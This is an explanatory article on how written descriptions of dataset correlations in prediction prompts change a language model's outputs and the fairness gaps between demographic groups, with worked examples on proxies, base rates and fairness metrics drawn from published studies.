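# Describing dataset correlations in prompts: effects on a language model's predictions across demographic groups

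## What a correlation description is and how it enters a prompt

Large language models can predict from a short written profile whether a person earns a high income, will repay a loan, will find housing or has an illness. People who use a model this way often add a few sentences to the prompt about what past data show, for example that high earners tend to have degrees. A sentence like this is a correlation description, which states how a dataset's features (its columns, such as education or age) or groups of people relate to the outcome. Adding one may make the predictions more accurate. It may also change who gets a favourable prediction, and this change may affect women and men, or Black and white applicants, unequally.

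A complete prompt for income prediction can be quite short:

> Task: Predict whether this person earns more than $50,000 a year.
>
> What the data show: High earners tend to have degrees, to work in management and to be married. They also work longer hours.
>
> Answer with one of: yes, no.
>
> Person: age: 41; sex: female; education: bachelor's degree; occupation: sales; marital status: divorced; hours per week: 45

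The person in the prompt above is invented, but the layout follows *TABLET* (Slack and Singh, 2023), a set of 20 prediction tasks for testing how well models learn from written instructions. Its prompts contain a title, the instructions, the permitted answers, any labelled examples, and finally the record. In the prompt above, the line on what the data show is the correlation description. Without that line, the model can still choose an answer for the person, using what it learned about income during training.

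*Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning* (Cherepanova, Lee and colleagues, 2024) used a longer description for the same task, with 1994 US census records from the Adult dataset. The description covers education, occupation, marriage, working hours and capital gains, first for high earners and then for low earners. It does not mention sex, although each record includes it.

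### Turning a table row into text

Data about people usually come as a table with one row per person. A language model takes text as input, so each row has to be converted to text, which researchers call serialization. The plainest method, used in *Language Model Representations for Efficient Few-Shot Tabular Classification* (2026), joins each column name to its value, as in the last line of the prompt above. Another method puts each pair into a fixed sentence ("The age is 41."). *TabXLLM* (2025) joins these sentences and adds a question to form the full input. *TabLLM*, by Hegselmann, Buendia and colleagues (2022), compared nine methods, including these two.

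Serialization affects what a model can infer about a person's group. Cherepanova and colleagues replace numeric codes with words, so that a 1 in the gender column becomes "male". Automatic rewriting can also add a gender that the row doesn't show. In some of Hegselmann and colleagues' formats, a second language model rewrites the row as prose. Two of the rewritten versions in their illustration call the person "she", although the row shown lists only age, education and gain.

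Even the labels for a field's values can affect a model's choices. In *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, Wu and Xiao (2026) asked four models to choose which of two simulated patients should come first. Some fields were linked to a hidden group and carried no information about who was sicker. The same categories appeared either as ordered levels, from 1 to 4, or as arbitrary two-letter codes. Switching a patient's fields to the other group's values shifted the choices of one model, Qwen3.7-max, by 26.8 percentage points with ordered levels and by 10.1 with codes. The shift was also larger with ordered levels for the other three models, by 5 to 10 points, though for one of them the difference was within the margin of error. This experiment used labelled examples and no correlation description, but it means that a comparison of two descriptions has to keep the serialization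 the same.

### Why people add descriptions

People usually describe correlations in a prompt because they lack labelled data, meaning past records with a known outcome. A conventional statistical model can find the correlations itself from thousands of labelled rows, but often not from a handful. Hegselmann and colleagues point to about 10,000 rare diseases, each with very few patients to build a risk model from. Slack and Singh also cite cost and privacy, since restrictions in finance and medicine often prevent institutions from sharing records. They imagine a doctor who knows a rare disease well writing down its symptoms for the model instead of collecting or sharing patient files.

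More recent work makes such descriptions part of the method. *Summarize-Exemplify-Reflect* (2025) puts rules mined from data into the prompt next to a few labelled examples. Cherepanova and colleagues assume that practitioners have little or no training data, but still think it reasonable to expect that they will write instructions for the task. However, they drew their own descriptions from the training portions of full datasets. One paragraph in their Adult prompt summarizes tens of thousands of rows, much more data than such a practitioner would have.

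### Kinds of addition

A prompt can include several kinds of sentence about a correlation, not all of which give the same information. The table shows an invented example of each, and of two other common additions that are easy to confuse with them.

| Addition | Example |
|---|---|
| Feature-outcome statement | High earners tend to have degrees. |
| Group-outcome statement | In these data, 50% of group A and 20% of group B earn more than $50,000. |
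| Statement linking a feature to a group | Most part-time workers in these data are women. |
| Importance cue | Education is the most predictive feature for this task. |
| Few-shot example | Age: 52; education: master's degree; hours per week: 50. Answer: yes. |
| Fairness instruction | Do not let the person's sex affect your answer. |

A feature-outcome statement links an ordinary feature to the outcome and gives the direction of the link. For example, the German credit prompt in Cherepanova and colleagues links large, long-term loans to bad credit risk. The same prompt also includes a statement that most customers are good risks, which mentions no feature or group but could plausibly raise approvals for everyone.

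A group-outcome statement links a demographic group to the outcome. It can be easy to miss among statements about ordinary features. The same researchers' health insurance prompt, for example, mentions after income and employment that disabled people are more likely to have public coverage. Whether a sentence counts as a group-outcome statement also depends on the prompt it appears in. Their Adult description links marriage to high income, which looks like a feature-outcome statement. But US credit rules in the eCFR (the federal government's online code of regulations) bar discrimination by marital status as well as by race, color, religion, national origin, sex and age, so a sentence about married people in a loan prompt is about a protected group.

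A statement linking a feature to a group does not include the outcome. A model could still combine the statement with what it already associates with the group, but whether models do this has to be tested.

An importance cue identifies a feature as highly predictive but need not give the direction of the correlation. Lee, Nwankwo and Zhou (2026), in *Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction*, tried one on records of 471 homeless clients of an outreach organisation. They fitted a random forest, a conventional model that combines many decision trees, to find the feature that best predicted later housing. They then added that feature, the best housing placement a client had reached before 2019, to the prompt for emphasis.

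Few-shot examples show a correlation without stating it. If most of the examples describing people with degrees have the answer "yes", the model has to infer the pattern. Wu and Xiao used both examples and description. In one condition the model received eighty patients with risk scores, and in another the prompt stated the scoring rule. Prediction is zero-shot if the prompt contains no labelled examples and few-shot if it contains some. A prompt with a long correlation description and no examples is therefore still zero-shot, even if someone derived the description from a large labelled dataset. The older literature can use these terms differently. Hegselmann and colleagues, for example, use "few-shot" for retraining the model on a few labelled rows, which changes the model itself.

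A fairness instruction specifies how a model should handle a correlation, and may not describe the correlation itself. Cherepanova and colleagues tried "Ignore sex completely when making predictions", and also told models to give women and men positive answers at the same rate. A model that follows one of these instructions may well fail the other. A fairness instruction can also contain a group-outcome statement. For example, one instruction that a language model wrote during their experiments calls for attention to years of work experience because women tend to have lower median incomes. Testing the whole sentence could not show which part affected the predictions.

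### Groups, proxies and rates

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, that law or policy restricts as a basis for decisions. A proxy is an unprotected feature that is statistically associated with a protected attribute. In the mortgage audit in *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), the models received the minority share of the neighbourhood's population and the neighbourhood's income relative to the wider area, but never the applicant's race.

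Even after the protected column is deleted, other columns can reveal the same information. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call these "redundant encodings". In the Adult records, for example, the relationship field has values such as "wife", which reveal a person's sex.

The remaining terms are rates, illustrated here with 200 invented people, 100 in each of two groups. A model answers "yes" when it predicts that a person's income is above $50,000.

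| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| Actual high earners | 50 | 20 |
| High earners who get a "yes" | 40 | 16 |
| Other people who get a "yes" | 10 | 8 |
| Base rate | 50% | 20% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 24% |
| True positive rate | 40/50 = 80% | 16/20 = 80% |
| False positive rate | 10/50 = 20% | 8/80 = 10% |

The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome, and the selection rate is the share that receives the positive prediction. The true positive rate is the selection rate among members of the group who have the outcome, and the false positive rate is the selection rate among those who do not.

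Demographic parity means equal selection rates across groups. Fairlearn is an open-source toolkit for measuring group gaps, and its *Common fairness metrics* documentation gives two ways to report parity. One is the difference between the highest and lowest rates, which is 0.50 − 0.24 = 0.26 here and would be 0 under parity. The other is the ratio of the lowest rate to the highest, which is 0.24 / 0.50 = 0.48 here and would be 1 under parity.

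Equal opportunity, which Hardt and colleagues introduced, requires equal true positive rates across groups. Both groups' rates are 80% here, so the same prediction passes. Equalized odds, from the same paper, also requires equal false positive rates. Fairlearn compares the groups on both rates and reports the larger difference. The true positive rates differ by 0 and the false positive rates by 0.10, so the result is 0.10 and the prediction narrowly fails.

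Now suppose the model changes its answers for group B only. It predicts "yes" for all 20 high earners and for 30 of the other 80 people. Both groups then have a selection rate of 50%, so demographic parity holds exactly. But the true positive rate is now 80% in group A and 100% in group B, so equal opportunity and equalized odds both fail by 0.20. Accuracy in group B also drops from 88% to 70%.

A model that made no mistakes would satisfy both of the other measures but fail demographic parity, because it would select 50 people in group A and 20 in group B, a parity difference of 0.30. Hardt and colleagues objected to demographic parity because it rules out even a perfect predictor when base rates differ. If a correlation description moved the model from the answers in the table to perfect ones, the parity difference would widen from 0.26 to 0.30 while the gap in false positive rates closed.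 Someone who reported only demographic parity would call that change harm, although it is an improvement under equalized odds.

Neither reading is right in general. Measures based on true and false positives treat the recorded outcome as correct, and Fairlearn warns that past bias in the data can make those records of little use. Demographic parity does not use the recorded outcome, so it avoids that problem but loses the information in those records.

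These numbers are not legal findings either. Many analysts treat a parity ratio below 0.8 as unfair, after the "four-fifths rule" in US employment law. According to Fairlearn, the rule has no validity outside that setting, and even there a low ratio does not prove discrimination. In credit, the US consumer finance regulator (CFPB) issued a rule in April 2026 that removed the "effects test" from its regulation and stated that the underlying statute does not recognise liability for disparate impact, meaning unequal results without intent (*12 CFR Part 1002*).

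### The question

The question is what happens to the gap between groups when only the description changes. The people, the model, the serialization, the permitted answers and any examples all stay the same. For selection rates, it comes down to two subtractions:

gap = selection rate of group A − selection rate of group B

effect of the description = gap with the description − gap without it

The same calculation works for true positive or false positive rates, and it can compare two wordings of a description instead of prompts with and without one. The sign of the difference between groups is worth keeping, because Fairlearn's difference is an absolute value and would stay at 0.26 if a description reversed the two groups' selection rates.

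Measuring how a description changes the gap between groups requires running the same model with and without it. Suppose the table above, with its 26-point gap, came from a prompt with a description. The description could have widened or narrowed the gap. If the model selects 45% of group A and 24% of group B without the description, the description added 5 points to a gap of 21. If it selects 60% and 24%, the description removed 10 points from a gap of 36.

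Published results often include no run without the correlation description. In Cherepanova and colleagues' study, every default prompt contained one. On the Adult data, the parity ratio between women and men under that prompt ranged from 0.36 for Mistral 7B to 0.78 for Llama 3 8B. Both models received the same wording, so much of the gap must depend on the model. We can't determine from these figures how much the description changed either ratio, because that would take a run without it.

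The mortgage audit makes two comparisons in one experiment. Agarwal and colleagues gave four models 8,373 real applications in two versions, one with the original neighbourhood's figures and one with those of a matched, mostly white neighbourhood. This is a counterfactual replacement, because only the fields linked to a group change. Under the plain prompt, Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7% of applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, and 34.0% of the same applications with the white neighbourhood's figures. That gap measures the effect of the neighbourhood fields under one prompt. To measure the effect of the prompt, the researchers repeated all the pairs under three fairness instructions and compared the gaps. The instructions did not reliably shrink the gaps, which grew in some conditions. The audit did not test a correlation description, but its design is the right one for measuring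 how such a description affects predictions across groups.

The comparison also needs many people. Chhikara, Vedula and colleagues (2024), in *Few-Shot Fairness*, point out that group fairness is a property of a population, while a typical prompt contains one record. A model that handles one person at a time has no information about the selection rates it is producing. A single changed answer is also not enough to judge a description's effect. Hegselmann and colleagues note that language models are very sensitive to the exact wording of their input, so an unrelated sentence might have changed that answer too.

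There are three views on what the comparison should show. The first is that a correlation description is evidence about the population, which the model should use as a careful statistician would. The second is that the description introduces stereotypes and proxies into decisions about individuals, whether or not it improves accuracy. The third is that the description changes little, because what a model learned in training affects its predictions more than a few sentences in a prompt do.

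## The case for telling the model what the data show

On the first view, a prediction prompt is a statistical problem in which the model must estimate the chance of an outcome from one person's record. A true sentence about how often similar people had that outcome should improve the estimate. A description can also stand in for records that privacy rules keep an institution from sharing. Leaving the description out does not make the prediction neutral, because the model must then rely on its training text for how education relates to income or how many borrowers default, and that text may reflect another country or decade.

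### What the model guesses without a description

Those guesses can be unreliable. In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025) gave four models 316 yes-or-no prediction tasks from 31 datasets, without labelled examples. They scored the models by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random person with the outcome above a random person without it. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The median AUC was 0.72 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.82 for GPT-4o. But GPT-4o-mini often scored below 0.5 on one column of a dataset and above 0.9 on another, so a model's success on one task does little to predict its success on the next.

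On many tasks, the models also set nearly everyone's risk too high, or nearly everyone's too low, even though they ranked people fairly well. Ren and colleagues conclude that the models had trouble matching the overall rate of the outcome even when they picked out the right features. A sentence in the prompt could state this base rate, but the researchers did not try adding one, so their experiment shows why a model might need the base rate but not whether it would use it.

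Larger models and more data in the prompt do not reliably solve the problem. In *TabXLLM*, seven general-purpose models averaged between 53% and 59% accuracy on 53 zero-shot classification tasks, and 32 labelled examples raised that only to between 59% and 61%. The paper's own model, trained specially on tables, reached 70% without examples, although it is smaller than five of the seven. In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) gave a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, whole training tables in its prompt and no tools. Its accuracy fell as the number of columns grew, while eight conventional methods held steady or improved. The model could still find and copy a column containing the answer among up to 60 others, so it seems to have trouble combining columns rather than reading them.

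That experiment used labelled examples and no descriptions, but it indirectly supports the first view. If someone summarizes the table beforehand with ordinary statistical software, the model doesn't have to do the combining that it does badly.

### How TABLET made its descriptions

Slack and Singh tested directly whether descriptions improve predictions. Their models date from 2023 or earlier, but their method for producing descriptions is still a clear example of how to get from a table to a paragraph:

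1. Fit a simple model to the full training data. One kind was a rule set, in which each rule tests a single feature and gives a probability. The other was a prototype classifier, which computes an average record for each class (a typical high earner and a typical low earner, for example) and assigns each new person to the nearer one.
2. Write the simple model's logic into a fixed template.
3. Ask GPT-3 to rewrite the template as a short paragraph, then check the paragraph against the template.

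Each dataset had ten paragraphs of each kind. One prototype paragraph for the Adult census data lists education, managerial work, marriage and long hours. A rule-set paragraph for the same data includes only marriage, and gives married people a 76% chance of a high income. US lending law protects marital status, so in a loan prompt this automatically generated summary would be an unintended statement about a protected group's outcomes.

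The first view assumes that the description is true, but some of these descriptions were wrong even after checking. The Adult rule-set paragraph describes a low income as likely for unmarried people but gives it a probability of 24%. Two descriptions of the Ebola data contradict each other. In one, a doctor should consider Ebola if the patient has not recently travelled abroad and rule it out if the patient has, while in the other, recent travel makes Ebola a certain candidate. The researchers had also rebalanced the diagnosis data, so the probabilities in these rules may not match the rates in the original records.

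Ten of the 20 datasets cover subjects such as income, credit and customer churn. The other ten are diagnosis tasks, in which the model predicts whether a particular disease could explain a patient's symptoms. For these, Slack and Singh also collected symptom descriptions from health websites and a professional medical manual. They ran each model with and without the added text and compared F1 scores, which fall when a model raises false alarms or misses real cases.

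The collected medical texts raised the F1 of Flan-T5, an open model from Google, by an average of 20% without labelled examples and 44% with four. For ChatGPT, the gains were 10% and 13%. The paper's abstract gives 44% and 13% as the gains without labelled examples, but its main text gives them as the gains with four. The main text reports both settings separately and is probably right.

Descriptions made from data also significantly improved all three models that received them, Flan-T5, Tk-Instruct and GPT-J. GPT-J had gained nothing from the medical texts, perhaps because those texts did not use the dataset's own column names. With the descriptions made from data, Flan-T5 also beat the simple models used to produce them, by 33% for prototypes and 91% for rule sets. It must therefore have added knowledge of its own, which is consistent with the first view, although a separate test with flipped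 descriptions raised doubts about how closely the models followed the text.

In the diagnosis tasks, a description also partly made up for missing training data. XGBoost, a conventional method, scored 0.38 when trained on four examples, while ChatGPT scored 0.68 with the same number of examples and a medical text. XGBoost trained on all the data scored 0.94. A description is therefore useful when nobody can share the data, but it is a poor substitute for data the user already has. These scores cover whole test sets, so they do not show whether groups such as women and men gained equally.

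### Whether descriptions help later models

Later results are less favourable. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Empowered Prototype Learning for Zero and Few-Shot Tasks on Tabular Data*, compare TABLET-style prompts with prompts that contain only labelled examples, both on GPT-3.5. With four examples, the average AUC over nine datasets was 64.9 with TABLET-style prompts and 65.2 with examples alone (on a scale where 100 is perfect). The averages were just as close with eight and sixteen examples. Differences on individual datasets were much larger. With four examples, the TABLET-style prompt scored 7 points higher on heart disease and 8 points lower on diabetes. Users therefore can't assume that adding a description to a prompt that already contains examples will help.

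In the same paper, the researchers also tried descriptions that involve no data. They asked GPT-3.5 which values of each feature were typical of each class, built prototypes from the answers, and classified people by their distance to these prototypes. This zero-shot method averaged an AUC of 76.1, against 69.8 when GPT-3.5 classified each row directly. *Zero-Shot Tabular Learning via Hypergraph Reasoning with LLMs* (2026) reports a similar advantage on nine benchmarks for methods that start from rules a language model writes for each class.

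These results complicate the argument from evidence. A description that a model writes from memory contains no new information about the dataset, but it can still improve the model's predictions, apparently by organising what the model had already learned. For example, when the researchers asked GPT-3.5 about the relationship field in Adult, it listed "Husband" and "Wife" as the values typical of high earners. Higher accuracy after adding a description is therefore not enough to show that the model learned something from it.

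Labelled examples seem to give a model something that task instructions don't. In *Evaluating LLM Understanding via Structured Tabular Decision Simulations* (2025), adding labelled examples to prompts that had only instructions and the record raised the best score on 15 datasets by an average of 0.15, or 27%. Part of that gain may come from the model learning the answer format, since the score also penalised badly formatted answers.

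Anyone repeating such tests on current models also has to choose datasets carefully, because the model may have memorised well-known ones. Garnelo and Czarnecki removed every example of one class from the prompt and asked Claude Opus 4.6 to label the missing cases. It recovered the original labels of the iris and breast cancer datasets almost perfectly, which it could only have done from memory. A description adds little when the model has memorised the answers, so a test on a famous dataset could understate how much a description would help with private records.

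### When a group-outcome statement should change a prediction

Most of the descriptions so far concern ordinary features. Statements about demographic groups are harder to judge, because the same true statement can justify different predictions for two people in one dataset and identical predictions in another.

The sentence "30% of group A repay their loans and 20% of group B do" is true in both of the invented worlds below, each with 1,000 people per group.

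In world one, some applicants have a favourable signal, such as a good reference. In both groups, 80% of the people who repay have the signal, as do 20% of those who don't. The signal is four times as common among people who repay, so its likelihood ratio is 4. Bayes' rule says how to combine it with the base rate:

odds after the signal = odds before the signal × likelihood ratio

Group A: (0.30 / 0.70) × 4 = 1.71, a probability of 63%

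Group B: (0.20 / 0.80) × 4 = 1.00, a probability of 50%

Counting people gives the same answer. In group A, 240 of the 380 people with the signal repay (63%), compared with 160 of 320 in group B (50%). Predictions for two applicants with the signal, one from each group, should therefore differ by 13 percentage points. A model that gave both applicants the same prediction would be wrong about at least one group.

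In world two, repayment depends only on a feature x, say a steady job. Of the people with x, 60% repay, and of those without it, 10% do, whichever group they belong to. The groups differ only in how many people have x, which is 40% of A and 20% of B. This produces the same base rates:

Group A: 0.40 × 60% + 0.60 × 10% = 30%

Group B: 0.20 × 60% + 0.80 × 10% = 20%

If the record shows that an applicant has x, the right prediction is 60% for either group.

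| | World one | World two |
|---|---|---|
| Base rates, A and B | 30% and 20% | 30% and 20% |
| What the record shows | The signal | Feature x |
| Correct prediction for A | 63% | 60% |
| Correct prediction for B | 50% | 60% |
| Difference that the data support | 13 points | None |

Bayes' rule still holds in world two, but the likelihood ratio of x is now 3.5 in A and 6 in B, which exactly cancels the difference in base rates. A model that learned a single average ratio of 4.5 from both groups and then applied the group base rates from the prompt would predict 66% for A and 53% for B. The data do not support this 13-point gap, which comes from counting the difference in x twice, once through the applicant's record and once through the group.

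The best prediction also depends on which features the record includes. If it omits x, then 30% and 20% are the best available predictions even in world two, because group membership serves as a proxy for the missing feature. Someone writing a description from data can improve on raw group rates by checking whether the groups still differ among people with the same recorded features, and describing only the difference that remains. In world two, if x is recorded, the description would be "60% of people with x repay, in both groups".

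A correct statement about group outcomes can widen the gap in decisions far more than it changes the probabilities. Suppose a lender in world one approves anyone whose predicted chance of repaying is at least 55%. If the model ignores group, it gives everyone with the signal a 57% chance of repaying, because 400 of those 700 people repay. The lender then approves 38% of A and 32% of B, a gap of 6 points. If the model uses the group rates, it predicts 63% for people with the signal in A and 50% for those in B. The lender still approves 38% of A but nobody in B, so the gap grows to 38 points. The probabilities are more accurate, but 160 people in B who would have repaid no longer get a loan.

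### Recognising real differences

Real data can fall between the two worlds. *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* reports that 35.9% of Black patients and 20.7% of white patients had a cardiovascular event within three years, a raw gap of about 15 points. With the other predictors in the risk model, leaving out race lowered the estimate for a Black patient at average risk by only about 3 points. A prompt that quoted the two raw rates beside a full medical record would encourage a language model to make a much larger adjustment.

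Diabetes is closer to world one, at least when the record is short. According to a study summary from the Shorenstein Center, a research centre at Harvard, racial and ethnic minorities, and Asian Americans in particular, are substantially more likely to develop diabetes than white Americans of comparable age and body mass index. A model given only age and body mass index would predict diabetes better if it also used race and ethnicity. Differences like this may reflect causes missing from the record. For lung cancer screening, *Methods for Using Race and Ethnicity in Prediction Models* mentions environmental and social factors that are hard to measure in a clinic. Removing race and ethnicity from the screening model substantially reduced African Americans' eligibility, which would have harmed the group with the greater need.

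Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that treating groups identically can be an error. They separate descriptive questions, which have factual answers, such as whether women are overrepresented in an occupation, from normative questions, which depend on values, such as whether employers should recruit more of one group. Of the 37 earlier fairness benchmarks they reviewed, 32 rewarded models for treating groups alike.

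Their benchmark has 16,000 questions, half of which call for different answers about different groups. Two models with nearly perfect scores on older fairness tests rarely scored above 0.75 out of 1 on it. Prompts asking for unbiased answers usually made models worse at recognising differences. Some models correctly said that women were overrepresented in an occupation, then denied it when asked to be fair. Prompts that encouraged models to recognise differences also led them to distinguish between groups where they should not. A sentence that encourages a model to use group differences in general would likewise help in one of the two worlds and do harm in the other.

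Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* that newer models still tend towards equal treatment. They tested ten models, including GPT-5.6-Luna, on the normative half of the same benchmark. Their method first asks the model whether group differences matter in the situation, then asks for a decision. In 28 of 40 combinations of model and dataset, it was the best of five methods at recognising relevant differences. Neither benchmark study tested correlation descriptions or predictions from personal records, but the two-step method suggests that such prompts could usefully ask the model to decide whether group still matters, given the record, before it predicts.

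More accurate probabilities do not always lead to better decisions. *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2025) compared risk estimates with and without race for cardiovascular disease, breast cancer and lung cancer. Without race, the estimates understated Black patients' risk of cardiovascular disease and lung cancer and overstated Asian patients' risk of breast and lung cancer. But 95% to 98% of people would get the same recommendation either way, because few were near the cut-off. For cardiovascular disease, estimates without race provided a net benefit of 388 per 10,000 people, where 1 is the value of correctly treating one person with the disease. Using race added 2. The effect was large for the lender in world one because everyone with the signal was close to the cut-off.

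Coots and colleagues assumed that the estimates with race were accurate, but in a well-known medical case, a race correction in the standard equation for kidney function wrongly made Black patients' kidneys appear healthier. According to *Critical Appraisal for Racial and Ethnic Equity in Clinical Prediction Models Extension*, this could delay their referral to specialists and their transplants. A national task force later had race removed from the equation. A prompt based on the old equation could have presented this error as an established fact about the data.

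Better measurements can sometimes replace group membership as an input. The makers of UTICalc, a calculator for urinary infections in young children, removed race and added the child's history of infection and the length of the fever. Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, found that the new version came closer to equal opportunity between Black children and others. The expected value of the outcomes, which they estimated from treatment costs, did not change significantly. UTICalc is a statistical model, but someone writing a prompt has a similar choice. Adding the features behind a group difference may make it unnecessary to state how the group correlates with the outcome.

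### Accuracy and permission

Even when group rates improve a prediction, a lender or employer may not be allowed to use them. In *City of Los Angeles v. Manhart* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against a city department that made female employees pay more than men into its pension fund because women live longer on average. The Court did not dispute the average, but it held that the law protects individuals, and many of the women who paid more would not live longer than the average man. A statement about group outcomes in a prompt also applies an average to individuals.

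*Beyond accuracy* (Munton, 2019) argues that an accurate generalisation about a demographic group can be flawed as knowledge, apart from any moral objection. For example, the sentence about repayment is equally accurate in the two worlds, but someone who knows only that sentence can't tell whether it should affect their judgement of a particular applicant.

The purpose of the prediction matters too. *Predictably unequal* distinguishes predictions in which everyone wants the same result, such as a loan, release from jail or a donor organ, from those that help patients choose their own treatment. Using race to rank loan applicants raises different ethical issues from using it to help a patient decide whether to take a statin. Most predictions about credit and housing are the first kind.

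The statistical case for using race can be strongest where the ethical objection is also strong. Coots and colleagues found that race added much more value when treatment was scarce. If only people with a cardiovascular risk above 12% could get statins, risk estimates that included race would add a net benefit of about 80 per 10,000 Black patients. The ethical objection is strong in this setting because rationing turns a patient's own medical choice into a competition with other patients.

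## The case that descriptions carry stereotypes and proxies into decisions

On the second view, an accurate description of a correlation can still make a model's decisions about individuals worse. It may lead the model to treat a group tendency as a fact about each member, or to give more weight to features that differ between groups. Both can happen even if the description never mentions a group.

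### A description that mentions marriage but not sex

In their Adult income prompt, Cherepanova and colleagues describe people who earn more than $50,000 as tending to be "married with a spouse". They built the description from the data with TABLET's prototype method, so nobody seems to have picked marriage to favour men.

Marital status differs sharply by sex in the Adult dataset. The status "Married-civ-spouse" covers most of the married people in it. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, counted 22,379 people with this status, and 88.9% of them were men. Men make up 66.8% of all 48,842 records, so about 61% of the men and 15% of the women have this status.

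It is accurate to describe high earners in the Adult dataset as mostly married. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) reports that 45% of married people in Adult have a high income, compared with 7% of everyone else. This means that about 86% of high earners are married. It would be false to say that married people tend to be high earners, because more than half are not.

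A model that confused the two statements and answered "yes" for every married person would select about 61% of men and 15% of women, a gap of 46 percentage points. The actual gap in high incomes is 20 points, with 31% of men and 11% of women earning that much. These figures are approximate because the two papers count marriage slightly differently. A real model also sees education, occupation and hours, so it would probably not answer "yes" for every married person. But "tend to be married" gives no numbers, so the model has to estimate how much weight to give marriage.

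A supporter of the first view could reply that marriage is useful information in its own right. If it mattered only as a sign of sex, the share of people with high incomes would differ by about 8 percentage points between married and unmarried people, but it differs by about 38. Sharma cites a US Federal Reserve definition under which a feature is a proxy only if it predicts the outcome solely through its link to the group, so marriage would not count as a proxy for sex. It can still widen the gap between women and men, because that only requires the feature to be more common in one group.

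### How extra weight on a feature changes the gap

The size of this effect is easy to calculate for a simple model that multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

score = constant + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Here x₁ could be 1 for a married person and 0 for anyone else. To get a group's average score, replace each feature with its average in the group. Subtracting group B's average score from group A's removes the constant:

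gap in average score = sum over features of weight × (mean in A − mean in B)

A description does not change the people or their features. It can only change the constant, which cancels out, and the weights:

change in gap = sum over features of change in weight × (mean in A − mean in B)

Suppose 60% of group A and 15% of group B have a feature, roughly like the shares of men and women who are married in the Adult dataset. If a model scores people from 0 to 1 and a description adds 0.10 to the feature's weight, the gap between the groups' average scores widens by 0.10 × (0.60 − 0.15) = 0.045, or 4.5 percentage points.

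Removing the protected attribute does not prevent this. Sex would be one more feature in the sum, so deleting it would remove only its own term and leave the 4.5 points from marriage unchanged.

A search for features that reveal a person's group may not find the ones that most affect the gap between groups. Sharma, who works for the lender Upstart, proposes a test that flags a value if it raises the odds of belonging to a group by a chosen factor, set at 19 in the Adult example. Marriage raises the odds of being a man only about fourfold, so the test does not flag it. The test does flag working in a private household, because 94% of the 242 people with that job are women. But those women are only 1.4% of all women in the data, so an extra 0.10 of weight on the job would change the gap by 0.14 points. The same weight on marriage would change it more than 30 times as much. Checking how a description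 affects the gap therefore requires knowing how common each feature is in each group, as well as how strongly it reveals the group.

A description can also narrow the gap. If 30% of group A and 40% of group B have a degree, an extra 0.10 of weight on degrees narrows the gap by 1 point. A description that stressed education could also lead a model to rely less on marriage, and reducing the weight on marriage by 0.10 would narrow the gap by 4.5 points. In a prompt for 2018 census data, Cherepanova and colleagues list teachers and registered nurses among the typical high earners, and cashiers and administrative assistants among the low earners. Most workers in all four occupations in the United States are women, so the description could move the gap between women and men in either direction.

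The formula uses averages for the people being scored, who may differ from the people in the dataset behind the description. The Adult dataset has about eight married men for every married woman, which can't be true of the whole US population in 1994. If a lender used the same description for a group of applicants in which women and men were equally likely to be married, putting extra weight on marriage would not change the gap between women's and men's average scores.

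A language model does not add up weighted features, so the formula is only a rough guide to its behaviour. Even in a model that does, decisions can change much more than scores near a cut-off, as in the earlier loan example. Suppose married applicants score 0.45, everyone else scores 0.35, and the cut-off is 0.50, so nobody gets a "yes". If a description adds 0.10 to the weight on marriage, married applicants score 0.55, and the married 60% of group A and 15% of group B get a "yes". The gap in average score between the groups grows by 0.045, but the gap in selection rates grows from 0 to 45 percentage points. If married applicants had started at 0.35 as well, the same description would have changed no decisions.

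### Four ways a description could change the gap

Extra weight on a proxy is one of four routes from a description to a different gap between groups.

| Route | Example of a description | What the model might do |
|---|---|---|
| Direct use of a group rate | 20% of group B repay their loans. | Lower its estimate for every member of B |
| Reweighting a proxy | High earners tend to be married. | Count marriage for more, for women and men alike |
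| Inferring the group or recalling a stereotype | High earners work long hours. | Guess that a part-time worker is a mother and assume she earns little |
| A shift in strictness | Most customers are good risks. | Approve more people in every group |

A single sentence of description could have several of these effects at once. The evidence is strongest for the direct use of group rates, but the main experiments used labelled examples rather than written descriptions.

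### Group rates in labelled examples

Recasens, Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation*, tested how closely models follow a group rate in their prompt. They gave four open models sets of example census records and asked them to generate more, rather than to predict outcomes for real people. Organisations sometimes use such generated records to enlarge a small dataset. The researchers varied the share of high earners among the women in the examples and kept it at 50% among the men. The prompt also asked for equal numbers of women and men, so that group size would not affect the comparison.

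The share of high earners among the generated women rose roughly in line with the share in the examples. In all four models, the share changed much more for women than for men. With Mixtral-8x7B, the share for generated men stayed near 50%, while with the smaller Mistral-7B it rose more along with the women's share. Qwen-70B, the largest of the four, was the most sensitive to the women's share in the examples.

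When the prompt contained 80 examples instead of 20, the rate among the women Mixtral generated was closer to the rate in the prompt, and the gap between women and men grew faster as the researchers changed the prompt's rate. More examples seem to move the model further from what it would have generated on its own.

The models could also pick up patterns that combined race and sex. In another test, the researchers raised the share of high earners among Black women and white men, and lowered it among white women and Black men. Granite-8B reproduced the pattern, more clearly with more examples. Someone who compared only women with men, or only Black people with white people, could miss it.

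Supporters of the first view could cite the same results, because a model that learns from evidence should follow the rates in its examples. This is good if the rates are accurate and still relevant after accounting for a person's other features, and bad if they are not. The experiment was designed to measure how far the models followed the examples, so it does not show whether following them was good or bad.

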